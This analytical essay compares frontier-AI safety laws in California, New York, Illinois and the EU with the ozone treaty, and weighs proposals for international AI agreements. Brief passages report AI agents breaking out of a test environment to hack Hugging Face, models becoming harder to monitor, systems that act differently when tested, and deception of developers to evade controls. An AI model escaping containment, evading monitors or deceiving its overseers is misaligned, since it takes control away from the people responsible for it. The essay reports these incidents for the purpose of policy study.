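The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* goes further than the state laws. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework. For the main severe risks, they must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier their models have reached.

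Measure 4.2 is close to the pause commitment in the Seoul text. Signatories may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must allow a safety margin for problems such as tests missing some of the model's abilities.

Once its model is on the market, a signatory assesses its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on the framework. It must log each change with the reasons and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

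| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | Rules apply from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026, or 2027 for older models |
| Company must have a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the Code |
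| Company must obey it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the Code |
| Minimum content | Ten subjects | Ten subjects | Ten subjects | Required subjects, measurable tiers and the state of the art |
| After a change | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Log reasons; send to AI Office within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

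### What the laws prevent

SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, and the law did not prevent the change. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been the company's legally required framework, Anthropic would only have had to publish the new version and its reasons, which it did anyway.

The duty to follow a published framework is still useful between revisions. Suppose a developer has promised ten days of outside testing before each release, and a rival launches a product on day four. A developer bound only by the Seoul pledges could release its model that day and explain later. In California, it would risk a penalty unless it changed its framework first. It could make that change the same day, though, and the public might not see the new version for up to 30 days.

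The EU Code makes loosening harder. If a better test for biological risk becomes established, signatories are generally expected to adopt it, even if their old frameworks didn't include it. This resembles a competitor clause that makes each firm match its strongest rival, with the advantage that a test remains part of the state of the art even if the company that invented it stops using it. The minimum standard is imprecise, and companies may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

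Anthropic also remains a signatory of the Code, so Measure 4.2 applies to it even though its own policy no longer contains a promise to pause. The company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and might argue that its models add little to a danger that rivals have already created. But the AI Office can read and challenge those criteria, which nobody has the authority to do under the Seoul commitments.

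### Penalties and vague promises

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises may encourage them to promise less. If two developers each release three models with five days of outside testing per model, their liability depends on what they promised. A developer that promised ten days has broken its framework three times and could owe California up to $3 million, while one that promised "appropriate" testing has probably broken nothing, although it did the same amount of testing.

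The state fines are small for companies of this size. For one violation, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk at most $1 million in California, or 0.005 per cent of that revenue, compared with up to $600 million in the EU. Its lawyers may worry more about a public lawsuit than about the fine, but both give them a reason to prefer loose wording.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 shows how a company can limit its legal obligations. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Its announcement, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), described the older policy as voluntary and said it could go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. SB 53 therefore does not require Anthropic to keep a promise that appears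 only in the voluntary policy.

The law binds Anthropic to the compliance framework it wrote to meet legal requirements, not to its safety roadmap, so readers who see an ambitious promise need to check which document it is in. There is a reasonable case for keeping the two separate, since the company would probably set fewer goals in the roadmap if all of them were legally enforceable. The separation also doesn't prove that the compliance framework is vague.

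California gives the voluntary policy some legal weight. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could be liable for claiming to test every model when it secretly doesn't, but it makes no false statement if it openly drops the promise.

A dispute over OpenAI shows how unclear wording can help a company. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require for models with high cyberattack capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can take such a complaint to court.

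Still, the penalties cannot explain most of the vagueness in today's frameworks, because the SaferAI researchers found the same vagueness in frameworks written before any of these state laws took effect. A better test would be to score the same companies again after several years of enforcement. If the binding documents became less specific while the voluntary ones did not, the penalties would be the likely cause.

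Legislators can also counter the incentive by requiring precision. New York's requirement for detail does this weakly, and the EU Code's requirement for measurable tiers does it better. A company that replaced a measurable tier with the word "appropriate" would breach the Code.

### How far Seoul led to these laws

The voluntary safety frameworks were both a model for the state laws and, because they were so uneven, a reason for passing them. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislators adopted almost the same passage. The laws came after companies made their pledges in Seoul in May 2024, but these findings support a weaker link than the timing suggests.

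Neither set of findings mentions Seoul. California's legislators credit a state working group on frontier models, which Governor Gavin Newsom set up after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced that bill three months before the Seoul summit, and it would also have required developers to follow a written safety protocol. A California Legislature analysis lists three American advocacy groups as the sources of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

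Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there is no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Illinois act contains no legislative findings. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared it to the safeguards governments built around cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported.

The Seoul summit cannot have caused the EU's basic duties, because negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023 and member governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the summit opened. The Code came later, but its recitals refer to the Act. The Code does have one link to Seoul. When signatories list possible risks, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel and other bodies the office endorses for this purpose. The Code's example of such a body is the network of AI safety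 institutes, which began with the Seoul Statement of Intent. This requirement gives expert evidence a role in companies' decisions that it has never had at the summits.

Seoul probably helped more indirectly, by prompting more companies to publish frameworks. By 2025 legislators could reasonably call this an industry practice, and a developer could hardly object that writing a framework was impossible. However, the legislators left out part of the pledge, as none of the three state laws requires a company to stop if it cannot keep the risk below its threshold.

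### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines. Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

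The first serious test came when AI agents broke into outside organisations. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) writes that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the hack from a company blog post.

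Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. This is probably because many of the Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market, and an escaped model may still be unreleased. The Code also asks signatories to manage risks during development, which may help cover such models.

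*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more details in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. There is no sign yet that it has done so.

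The letter also pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and called for more capacity to check those declarations. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had similarly said that the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff, because a regulator can contest a company's risk assessment only if it employs people who understand how the company made it.

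State officials may learn less about such incidents. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that harmed nobody would probably fall outside the definition unless it involved such deception.

### Attempts to weaken, override or postpone

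New York loosened its law before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, so a first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million and a later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original bill would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law omits this ban, which was the closest any of the three states had come to a minimum safety standard.

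California's law therefore set both the minimum and the maximum for New York's. Illinois then went beyond both states by requiring audits. State requirements were thus both loosened and tightened, depending on what each governor and legislature would accept at the time.

Having three similar state laws makes the commitments harder to loosen in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together the laws amount to a national standard, since developers will operate their models in all three states. If California repealed its framework duty, a developer would still have to meet New York's, so the developer would gain little unless the other states followed.

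Congress could remove that barrier with a single act, because federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed SB 315 seven months later.

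Supporters of a single federal law argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as adding to a patchwork, although the three state laws overlap heavily. A strict federal law could be an improvement, since it would cover every state and be harder for any one of them to weaken. The danger for a ratchet is that a federal law could replace the state duties with fewer or weaker ones.

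Safety advocates saw that danger in a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. No state has the power to stop a release. The bill would have given the federal government that power, but the government could seldom have used it.

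The state laws themselves offer limited protection. California lets a developer follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict, and it must withdraw that option if they no longer are. Illinois also requires equivalent audits. These clauses prevent a company from choosing an easier federal rule, but they cannot stop Congress from imposing one, and California's SB 53 explicitly gives way where federal law pre-empts it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, so a purely deregulatory bill now looks less likely to pass.

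EU legislators have postponed other parts of the AI Act. The duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, were due in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028. The same amendment also tightened the law by banning systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

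The postponement left the enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged, but it shows that a statutory deadline lasts only as long as a majority supports it. The EU moved the high-risk deadline even though companies had known about it for two years and some had presumably spent money preparing for it.

### Review clauses and the power to tighten

All three states have scheduled reviews, but the reviewers can mostly just recommend changes. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, taking into account new evidence and international standards. The legislature decides whether to make the changes. The responsible offices in New York and Illinois will publish annual reports with any recommended changes to the law, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

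New York's office can also adopt regulations to carry out the act, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if these would help safety and transparency. It could, for example, make companies publish more information after an incident without waiting for a new law. This power covers disclosure, so it probably does not let the office order a company to lower a risk threshold.

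A fixed computing threshold can loosen a law without anyone voting to change it. As developers learn to train better models with less computing power, more models fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If state officials count operations the same way, the duties to assess and report on frontier models do not apply to those releases. California's first review, due by 1 January 2027, could recommend a new definition, but only the legislature can adopt it.

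The EU has the opposite problem, in that its rules may cover too many models. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of its code of practice meant it for about five to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The Commission can change this threshold itself unless the Parliament or the member governments object. No other provision in these laws is as close to the Montreal Protocol's procedure for adjusting its ozone controls, although the chairs wanted the Commission to use its powers to narrow the rules to the most advanced models.

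The Code can also change without new legislation. Its chairs asked the Commission to set up a regular process for updating it, with a review perhaps every two years and emergency updates in rare cases. A company could refuse to sign a stricter version, but it would then have to show the AI Office in some other way that it was complying with the Act. The burden of refusing would depend on how much the office demanded from companies outside the Code.

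## The case for starting weak and strengthening later, tested on frontier AI

Within Europe, the Commission can change which models the AI Act covers as the technology develops. No international body has a similar power over frontier AI. People who support the summits anyway usually argue that stronger rules can grow out of the weak arrangements that exist now. Their argument has five premises:

1. Weak terms bring in the governments and companies that matter.
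2. Taking part produces knowledge about the hazard and makes it cheaper to control.
3. Some body turns that knowledge into stricter duties.
4. Members gain more by staying than by leaving.
5. The duties get stricter at least as fast as the hazard grows.

All five conditions held for ozone after 1987, and the argument depends on all of them. An agreement that everyone joins stays weak if nobody can tighten it. If members tighten it too slowly, the problem will have changed by the time the rules are strict.

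### Soft law as a first step

Lawyers call an agreement "hard law" when it is legally binding, it is precisely worded, and an outside body such as a court can interpret it. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these counts, so governments can usually agree on it faster and keep more freedom to decide for themselves. The Seoul company commitments are very soft because they are not legally binding, leave most of the terms to each company, and don't appoint an outside body to interpret them.

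Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, explain why states often begin with weak commitments. Cooperation sometimes starts with a "big bang", they write, but it typically advances through intermediate steps such as non-binding declarations, vague undertakings and agreements among a few states. Governments may be unsure how serious a problem is, how reliable their partners are, or how voters will react. A limited first step lets them commit only as much as they are comfortable with and learn more before the next one. They can begin with modest content, few members or little legal force, and add the rest later.

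States began addressing ozone depletion with the Vienna Convention, a binding treaty that contained almost no duties. The ministers at Seoul took up a serious subject, thresholds for severe risk, but in a text that bound nobody.

Abbott and Snidal explain how willing governments move from one level of cooperation to the next, taking on more "as they are ready to do so". A ratchet has to keep working when some governments are no longer willing, and their theory is less useful for that case.

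In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs doubts the "transformationalist" view that progress comes mainly from states changing their minds as they take part. In a set of environmental agreements, Downs found a correlation of 0.74 between the depth of cooperation and the level of enforcement, so enforcement statistically accounts for about 55% of the variation in depth. The correlation does not show which came first, and states that already wanted deep cooperation may have been the ones that accepted enforcement. Still, it suggests that deep agreements seldom rely on goodwill alone.

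Downs developed the criticism with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000). They objected to the advice to start with easy terms and as many members as possible. A state that joins because the terms are easy gets a say in whether to make them harder.

Suppose five countries would accept a rule requiring at most 30, 25, 20, 5 and 0 days of independent testing before a developer releases a model. If all five have to agree, they get 0 days. The first three could agree on 20 days and let the others join later on the same terms. This works well if most developers are in the first three countries. If most are in the last two, the 20-day rule covers hardly any frontier models, and the strict group has little to offer the outsiders.

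*New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) offers a third position. It describes a kind of global governance built on continual revision and open participation, both of which the ozone regime had. AI developers also revise their safety frameworks often, but they have weakened some commitments while strengthening others, so frequent revision does not guarantee stricter rules.

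### Who came in on weak terms

In the mid-1980s a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont had long opposed controls, but in 1986 it began to support an international limit, partly because the United States might otherwise have acted alone and left European competitors free to keep selling. In March 1988 its chairman told senators that drastic cuts were unnecessary. About three weeks later, after a scientific panel had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

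The mild terms of the 1987 Montreal Protocol probably made it easier to strengthen later. A company can plan for a 50 per cent cut in CFCs over a decade, and once it has started planning, a full phase-out is less of a shock.

Frontier AI also has few producers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected international governance to focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies. Most of the important actors, including the US and China, have taken part in the summits at some point. The leading American developers signed the Seoul commitments, while Alibaba and DeepSeek signed a separate Chinese set.

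This premise therefore holds fairly well for attendance but less well for obligations. A government can endorse a summit declaration and do nothing, whereas even the mildest version of the Montreal Protocol required members to freeze and then cut their consumption.

### Learning and the price of control

Governments and companies learned from taking part in the ozone regime. Atmospheric scientists measured how much ozone was disappearing, and technical experts, many of them from industry, worked out how to do without CFCs. A refrigerator that uses a different chemical keeps food just as cold. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to earn more from the substitutes.

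For some risks, AI developers have something like a substitute, a safer version of the same product that governments could require. For example, a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens leaves a model just as useful to almost all its customers, and companies get better at building such filters as they find the holes in them.

The risk from automated AI research is different because companies want the same speed that makes it dangerous. A model that can do the work of a research team could speed up AI development beyond anyone's control. A developer that gives up this ability has no equivalent product to sell instead, so restraint will remain expensive even if experience makes the model easier to supervise.

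The size of the hazard is also harder to establish for AI. Anyone with the right instruments can measure the ozone layer, but estimates of AI risk still depend heavily on judgement, and experts disagree widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform humans.

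More disclosure will only partly close this gap. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes between systems that outsiders cannot assess because their owners keep them secret and systems that adjust their behaviour when they detect a test. Publication solves only the first problem. This distinction does not depend on the paper's ratings of six governance arrangements, which are one person's judgement.

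The companies and the government institutes have learned a good deal about testing and safeguards since 2023. But they have not produced a numerical measure of the hazard that governments could write into an agreement, as the parties to the ozone treaty did with tonnes of CFCs.

### Turning evidence into duties

The adjustment procedure did this for ozone. The AI summits have no such procedure, and no government or company has to respond to the scientific report.

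In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) examined how four prominent sets of AI rules can adapt: the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, China's interim measures on generative AI, President Biden's executive order, and the EU AI Act. All four could change, and President Trump had already revoked the executive order, but none specified what information should prompt a change. Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect, since rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail.

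The ozone parties set a date for reviewing the evidence and had a procedure for acting on it, but they did not define a trigger either. Governments could do the same for AI without first agreeing which test result would justify a stricter rule. At present, a government that wants to postpone the question can say the evidence is not yet good enough, and it has no deadline for looking again.

### Why countries stayed in the ozone treaty

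The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it was self-enforcing. No world government could compel countries to take part, but in Barrett's account they did better by joining and complying than by staying out.

For some countries the phase-out was worth far more than it cost. The US government estimated in the late 1980s that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the US had made the cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost.

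Other countries expected to gain much less, so the trade bans and the Multilateral Fund mattered more to them. Their position can be written as a simple condition. A country joins if

own benefit + payment + trade losses avoided > cost of the controls

Suppose the controls would cost a country 10 and bring it a benefit of 4, while staying outside would cost it 0.1 in lost trade for every member country. Without any payment, it joins once there are more than 60 members, because 4 + 0.1 × 60 = 10. A payment of 2 lowers that number to 40. Membership can therefore grow slowly for a while and then very quickly, because each country that joins increases the trade the rest lose by staying out. Once everyone has joined, members no longer need to use the trade bans, but the threat of them still discourages countries from leaving.

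Most of the terms in this condition are disputed for frontier AI. A government that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will estimate its own benefit as close to zero. The cost depends on who else holds back. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

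On those figures, each of the two countries gives up much less by restraining itself when the other does too. Both might prefer a mutual limit to a race, but only if each could tell that the other was keeping to it. Parties to the ozone treaty could check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported more CFC-11 in the atmosphere than official figures could explain, and researchers later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Air samples can't reveal a secret training run, so inspectors would need to find the chips.

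### Chips, markets and money as incentives

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless an international agency had found that the country met agreed safety standards. Its model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. Belfield describes access to advanced chips as a key incentive for countries to take part. Like the ozone trade bans, the export restriction would give them a commercial reason to join.

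The scheme has some practical advantages. Many steps in making the chips each depend on one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under international export controls each have six to 59 manufacturers. The chip companies are in the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of allies could start the scheme. A country can't evade it for long by stockpiling chips, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

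Belfield also acknowledges that the controls would give outsiders a stronger reason to smuggle chips, make their own or train models with less computing power, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that divided the world into those allowed the chips and those not. China might see the system as hostile, although Belfield points out that it would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips that American export controls already withhold.

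The threat of withholding chips also works poorly against the countries that matter most. It has little force against American developers because the US leads the group that would withhold them, and China has been trying to make its own. The ozone trade bans, by contrast, put pressure on large producers as well as small importers, because a producer outside the treaty would lose its foreign customers. The chip controls are also less dependable than those bans because Washington can change them alone. In 2025, it stopped and then resumed sales of one Nvidia chip to China.

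Restricting access to markets might put more pressure on American and Chinese companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals, describes a plan by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify countries. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A developer in an uncertified country would lose foreign customers, much as CFC producers would have. The plan needs several large markets to join at the start, but the EU is the only large market that can already remove a frontier model from sale under a law written for the purpose.

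Payments are harder to copy. The Multilateral Fund could work out what it cost to convert a refrigerator factory and pay that amount. Richer countries could offer poorer ones computing power, access to models or a share in joint research, which Scholefield and colleagues discuss as incentives. These might persuade a country with no frontier developers to sign. But nobody can calculate how much the US or China would lose by holding back its best models, and no fund could cover the loss.

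### The pace of tightening

The parties to the ozone treaty had time to strengthen it. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the damage built up slowly, and a limit that came two years late was harmful but not disastrous. Assessments every four years, with extra meetings in between, were frequent enough, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

AI capabilities change within months. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to resist AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved about 2 per cent of them, but OpenAI's o3 model soon solved over 25 per cent, and much larger advances followed in 2026.

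Kolt and colleagues also argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. They compare it to closing borders in a pandemic, which is most useful early, when officials know least, and may achieve little once the disease is everywhere. This is a serious problem for starting weak and learning, because by the time governments know enough to agree on a strict rule, the model it was meant to stop may already be in wide use, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are on thousands of private computers.

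Rules based on computing power also loosen as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. Ho and colleagues later estimated, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), that it falls to about a sixth. The table shows how much more a developer could get out of the same legal limit over time.

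| Years since governments set the limit | Gain if efficiency triples each year | Gain if it rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 36 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 216 times |

To keep such a rule equally strict, a government would have to cut the limit by the same factor. If it reviewed the limit only every three years, the rule would become far looser between reviews. Scholefield and colleagues report proposals to revise computing thresholds once a year, or even every couple of months. No treaty body has made changes every couple of months on a subject this contentious, so a technical agency would probably have to make most of them.

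### Whether weak pledges delay stronger rules

Critics fear that voluntary pledges make things worse. A company that has signed one can tell legislators that it is already dealing with the problem, and a government can announce a success without passing a law. Officials also have limited time, and they may spend it negotiating declarations.

The history of CFCs offers some support for this. The US banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Public interest then faded, other uses of CFCs kept growing, and DuPont stopped looking for substitutes. The visible first step had removed much of the pressure for further action, which returned only after new scientific findings.

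For AI the evidence is mixed. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but more than a year later it had not introduced a bill. The voluntary arrangements may have made it easier to delay, though the government also had other reasons, including a wish to avoid a dispute with Washington. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed the first frontier AI bill four months after the Seoul summit. But he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, and did not argue that the companies' pledges were enough. A year later the legislature cited existing safety frameworks as a reason to make them compulsory.

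Supporters reply that no stronger agreement was available. This is convincing for a global deal in 2024, when China would not join the Seoul texts and the US Congress had passed no law on frontier models. It is less convincing for smaller groups. The EU was completing a binding law at the time, and the other governments at Seoul could have agreed on a date for doing the same, or at least named someone to draft the thresholds they had planned.

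The objection is strongest when those who made a weak pledge present it as an alternative to law. The New Delhi declaration comes close to this when it praises "industry-led voluntary measures". In Seoul, several participants described the pledges as a step towards regulation, which makes the pledges easier to use against a government that does not go on to regulate.

### Vienna as the closer match

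The ozone precedent also supports the case for voluntary AI commitments less than people often assume. The Montreal Protocol was weak in 1987 only compared with what followed, since it already had binding limits, a base year, trade bans and the adjustment procedure. It shows that states can tighten binding limits many times, but it is not an example of a voluntary pledge gradually becoming binding.

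The summits are more like the Vienna Convention, which set no limits. Governments agreed on binding limits two and a half years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Three years after the Bletchley summit, they are not negotiating any for frontier AI. The move from Vienna to Montreal also owed much to events that the convention did not cause. British scientists published their discovery of the ozone loss over Antarctica two months after governments adopted the convention, and the US began to push hard for an agreement.

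Even this comparison is generous, because Vienna was a treaty and the summit commitments are voluntary. Scholefield and colleagues identify the first legally binding international treaty on AI as the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Like Vienna, it sets out general duties and provides for a conference of the parties. But China took no part in negotiating it, and it sets no limits on frontier models.

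If Vienna is the precedent, the summits are useful mainly as a place to negotiate once some shock has made governments willing. This claim is more modest than the five premises, and it depends on whether there is still time to act after the shock.

### Four proposals for the missing parts

Several researchers have designed institutions that would supply what the summits lack. The table compares four of their proposals with the six-part test.

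| Part of the test | Permanent summit secretariat | Framework convention with protocols | Conditional AI safety treaty | Draft superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable obligation | No | Only in the protocols | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduled review | Partly | Yes, if it includes a timetable | Partly | Yes, every three years |
| Expert assessment that feeds the review | Partly | Depends on the text | Yes | Yes |
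| Power to tighten | No | Only if a protocol grants it | Yes | Yes, if the US and China do not block it |
| Barrier to loosening | No | Partly | Weak | Yes |
| Reporting, consequences and reasons to stay | Reporting only | Depends on the text | Partly | Yes |

Belfield suggests a permanent secretariat, which is the cheapest option. Its small staff would work with each host, carry unfinished business from one summit to the next, and check that companies were keeping their commitments. If it had existed in 2024, its staff would have had the job of putting the severe-risk thresholds back on the agenda in Paris.

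The monitoring could start with public documents. The staff would check whether each company had published its framework, and compare the frameworks with one another, with national laws and with the findings of the government institutes. Later they could check conduct, such as whether a company that had promised a certain level of security for a dangerous model had that security when the model was ready. Checking conduct would need access to the company, which the Seoul signatories never promised.

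Governments could accept a secretariat without a treaty or a parliamentary vote. They would have to pay for it, and hosts would lose some freedom to start afresh. Most companies would have little to fear from a list of who had published what, and those that have published good frameworks might welcome it. Those without them would probably object, but their consent isn't necessary.

Belfield hopes that such arrangements would eventually grow into an International AI Agency, as nuclear safeguards grew. The International Atomic Energy Agency's first guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model inspection agreement came 13 years after its founding. This is good evidence that weak institutions can become strong, but it is less encouraging about speed. In 2010, 13 years before the Bletchley summit, the first large language models were still years away.

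José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend a framework convention, a broad treaty that sets out general duties first and adds detailed protocols later, as Scholefield and colleagues describe. To keep the treaty from staying vague, they would list the likely protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each one, and create an institution to verify compliance. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others have a similar plan with nine possible protocols for sharing AI's benefits and limiting its risks.

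States could sign the convention without accepting any limits, so many probably would. Villalobos and Maas suggest market access and a share of AI's benefits as further reasons to join. The plan would set dates for negotiations, which the summits lack, but those dates would not guarantee a result. Governments have had a framework convention on climate change since 1992 but have never given its members the power to raise one another's targets. If every AI protocol required ratification, the most reluctant states could stay out of each one.

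The first protocol would therefore matter more than the convention. Even if its limits were mild, it could let the parties tighten them by a qualified majority, as the Montreal Protocol did. Governments might be more willing to accept such a rule while the limits are still easy to meet, although the climate negotiators did not accept one.

**A conditional treaty.** Scholefield and colleagues prefer a treaty that begins with a working limit. It would set a computing threshold above which developers must undergo audits of their models, security and management. Government AI safety institutes would test the models during development. If they found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that the developer paused. The institutes would also revise the threshold.

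This would add the power to tighten commitments, which the summits lack. An institute could lower the threshold after a bad test result, without waiting for ministers to meet. It could also raise the threshold, and the proposal includes no rule to make that harder. Governments appoint the institutes' heads and pay their staff, so a government that wanted looser rules could get them by replacing people. Requiring most of the institutes to agree before anyone raises the threshold would help.

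Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes add other measures, which helps because some advanced models already fall below the computing thresholds in American law.

They say that the US and China would have to join, and they expect trade and benefit-sharing to be the most promising incentives. They also concede that the public and policymakers may have to see risk differently first, and that people may only react to concrete harm, which is why they want companies to report incidents. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were the kind of event they had in mind, but so far the break-ins have led to questions from the European Commission and not to treaty talks.

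**The superintelligence agreement.** Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote by far the strictest of the four. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's law begins to apply, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also restrict research into better algorithms and require inspections of every large group of AI chips. The aim is to prevent AI that far exceeds human abilities until people know how to make it safe.

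Under the draft, an Executive Council, initially the US and China, can amend the main articles by consensus. A technical body can change definitions and methods more quickly, subject to the Council's veto. It tests permitted models to check whether the thresholds are still low enough. Scher and colleagues suggest that negotiators could also borrow wording from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments.

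This resembles the ozone regime's division between adjustments and amendments, except that two governments, the US and China, would hold the power that nearly 200 ozone parties share. An amendment would bind all the other members without their agreement, but either government could block it. The same veto would prevent either government from loosening the limits alone.

A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters first. If it then tried to build superintelligence, it could face sanctions, sabotage or military strikes. Scher and colleagues admit that such threats can fail, as they did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested nuclear weapons.

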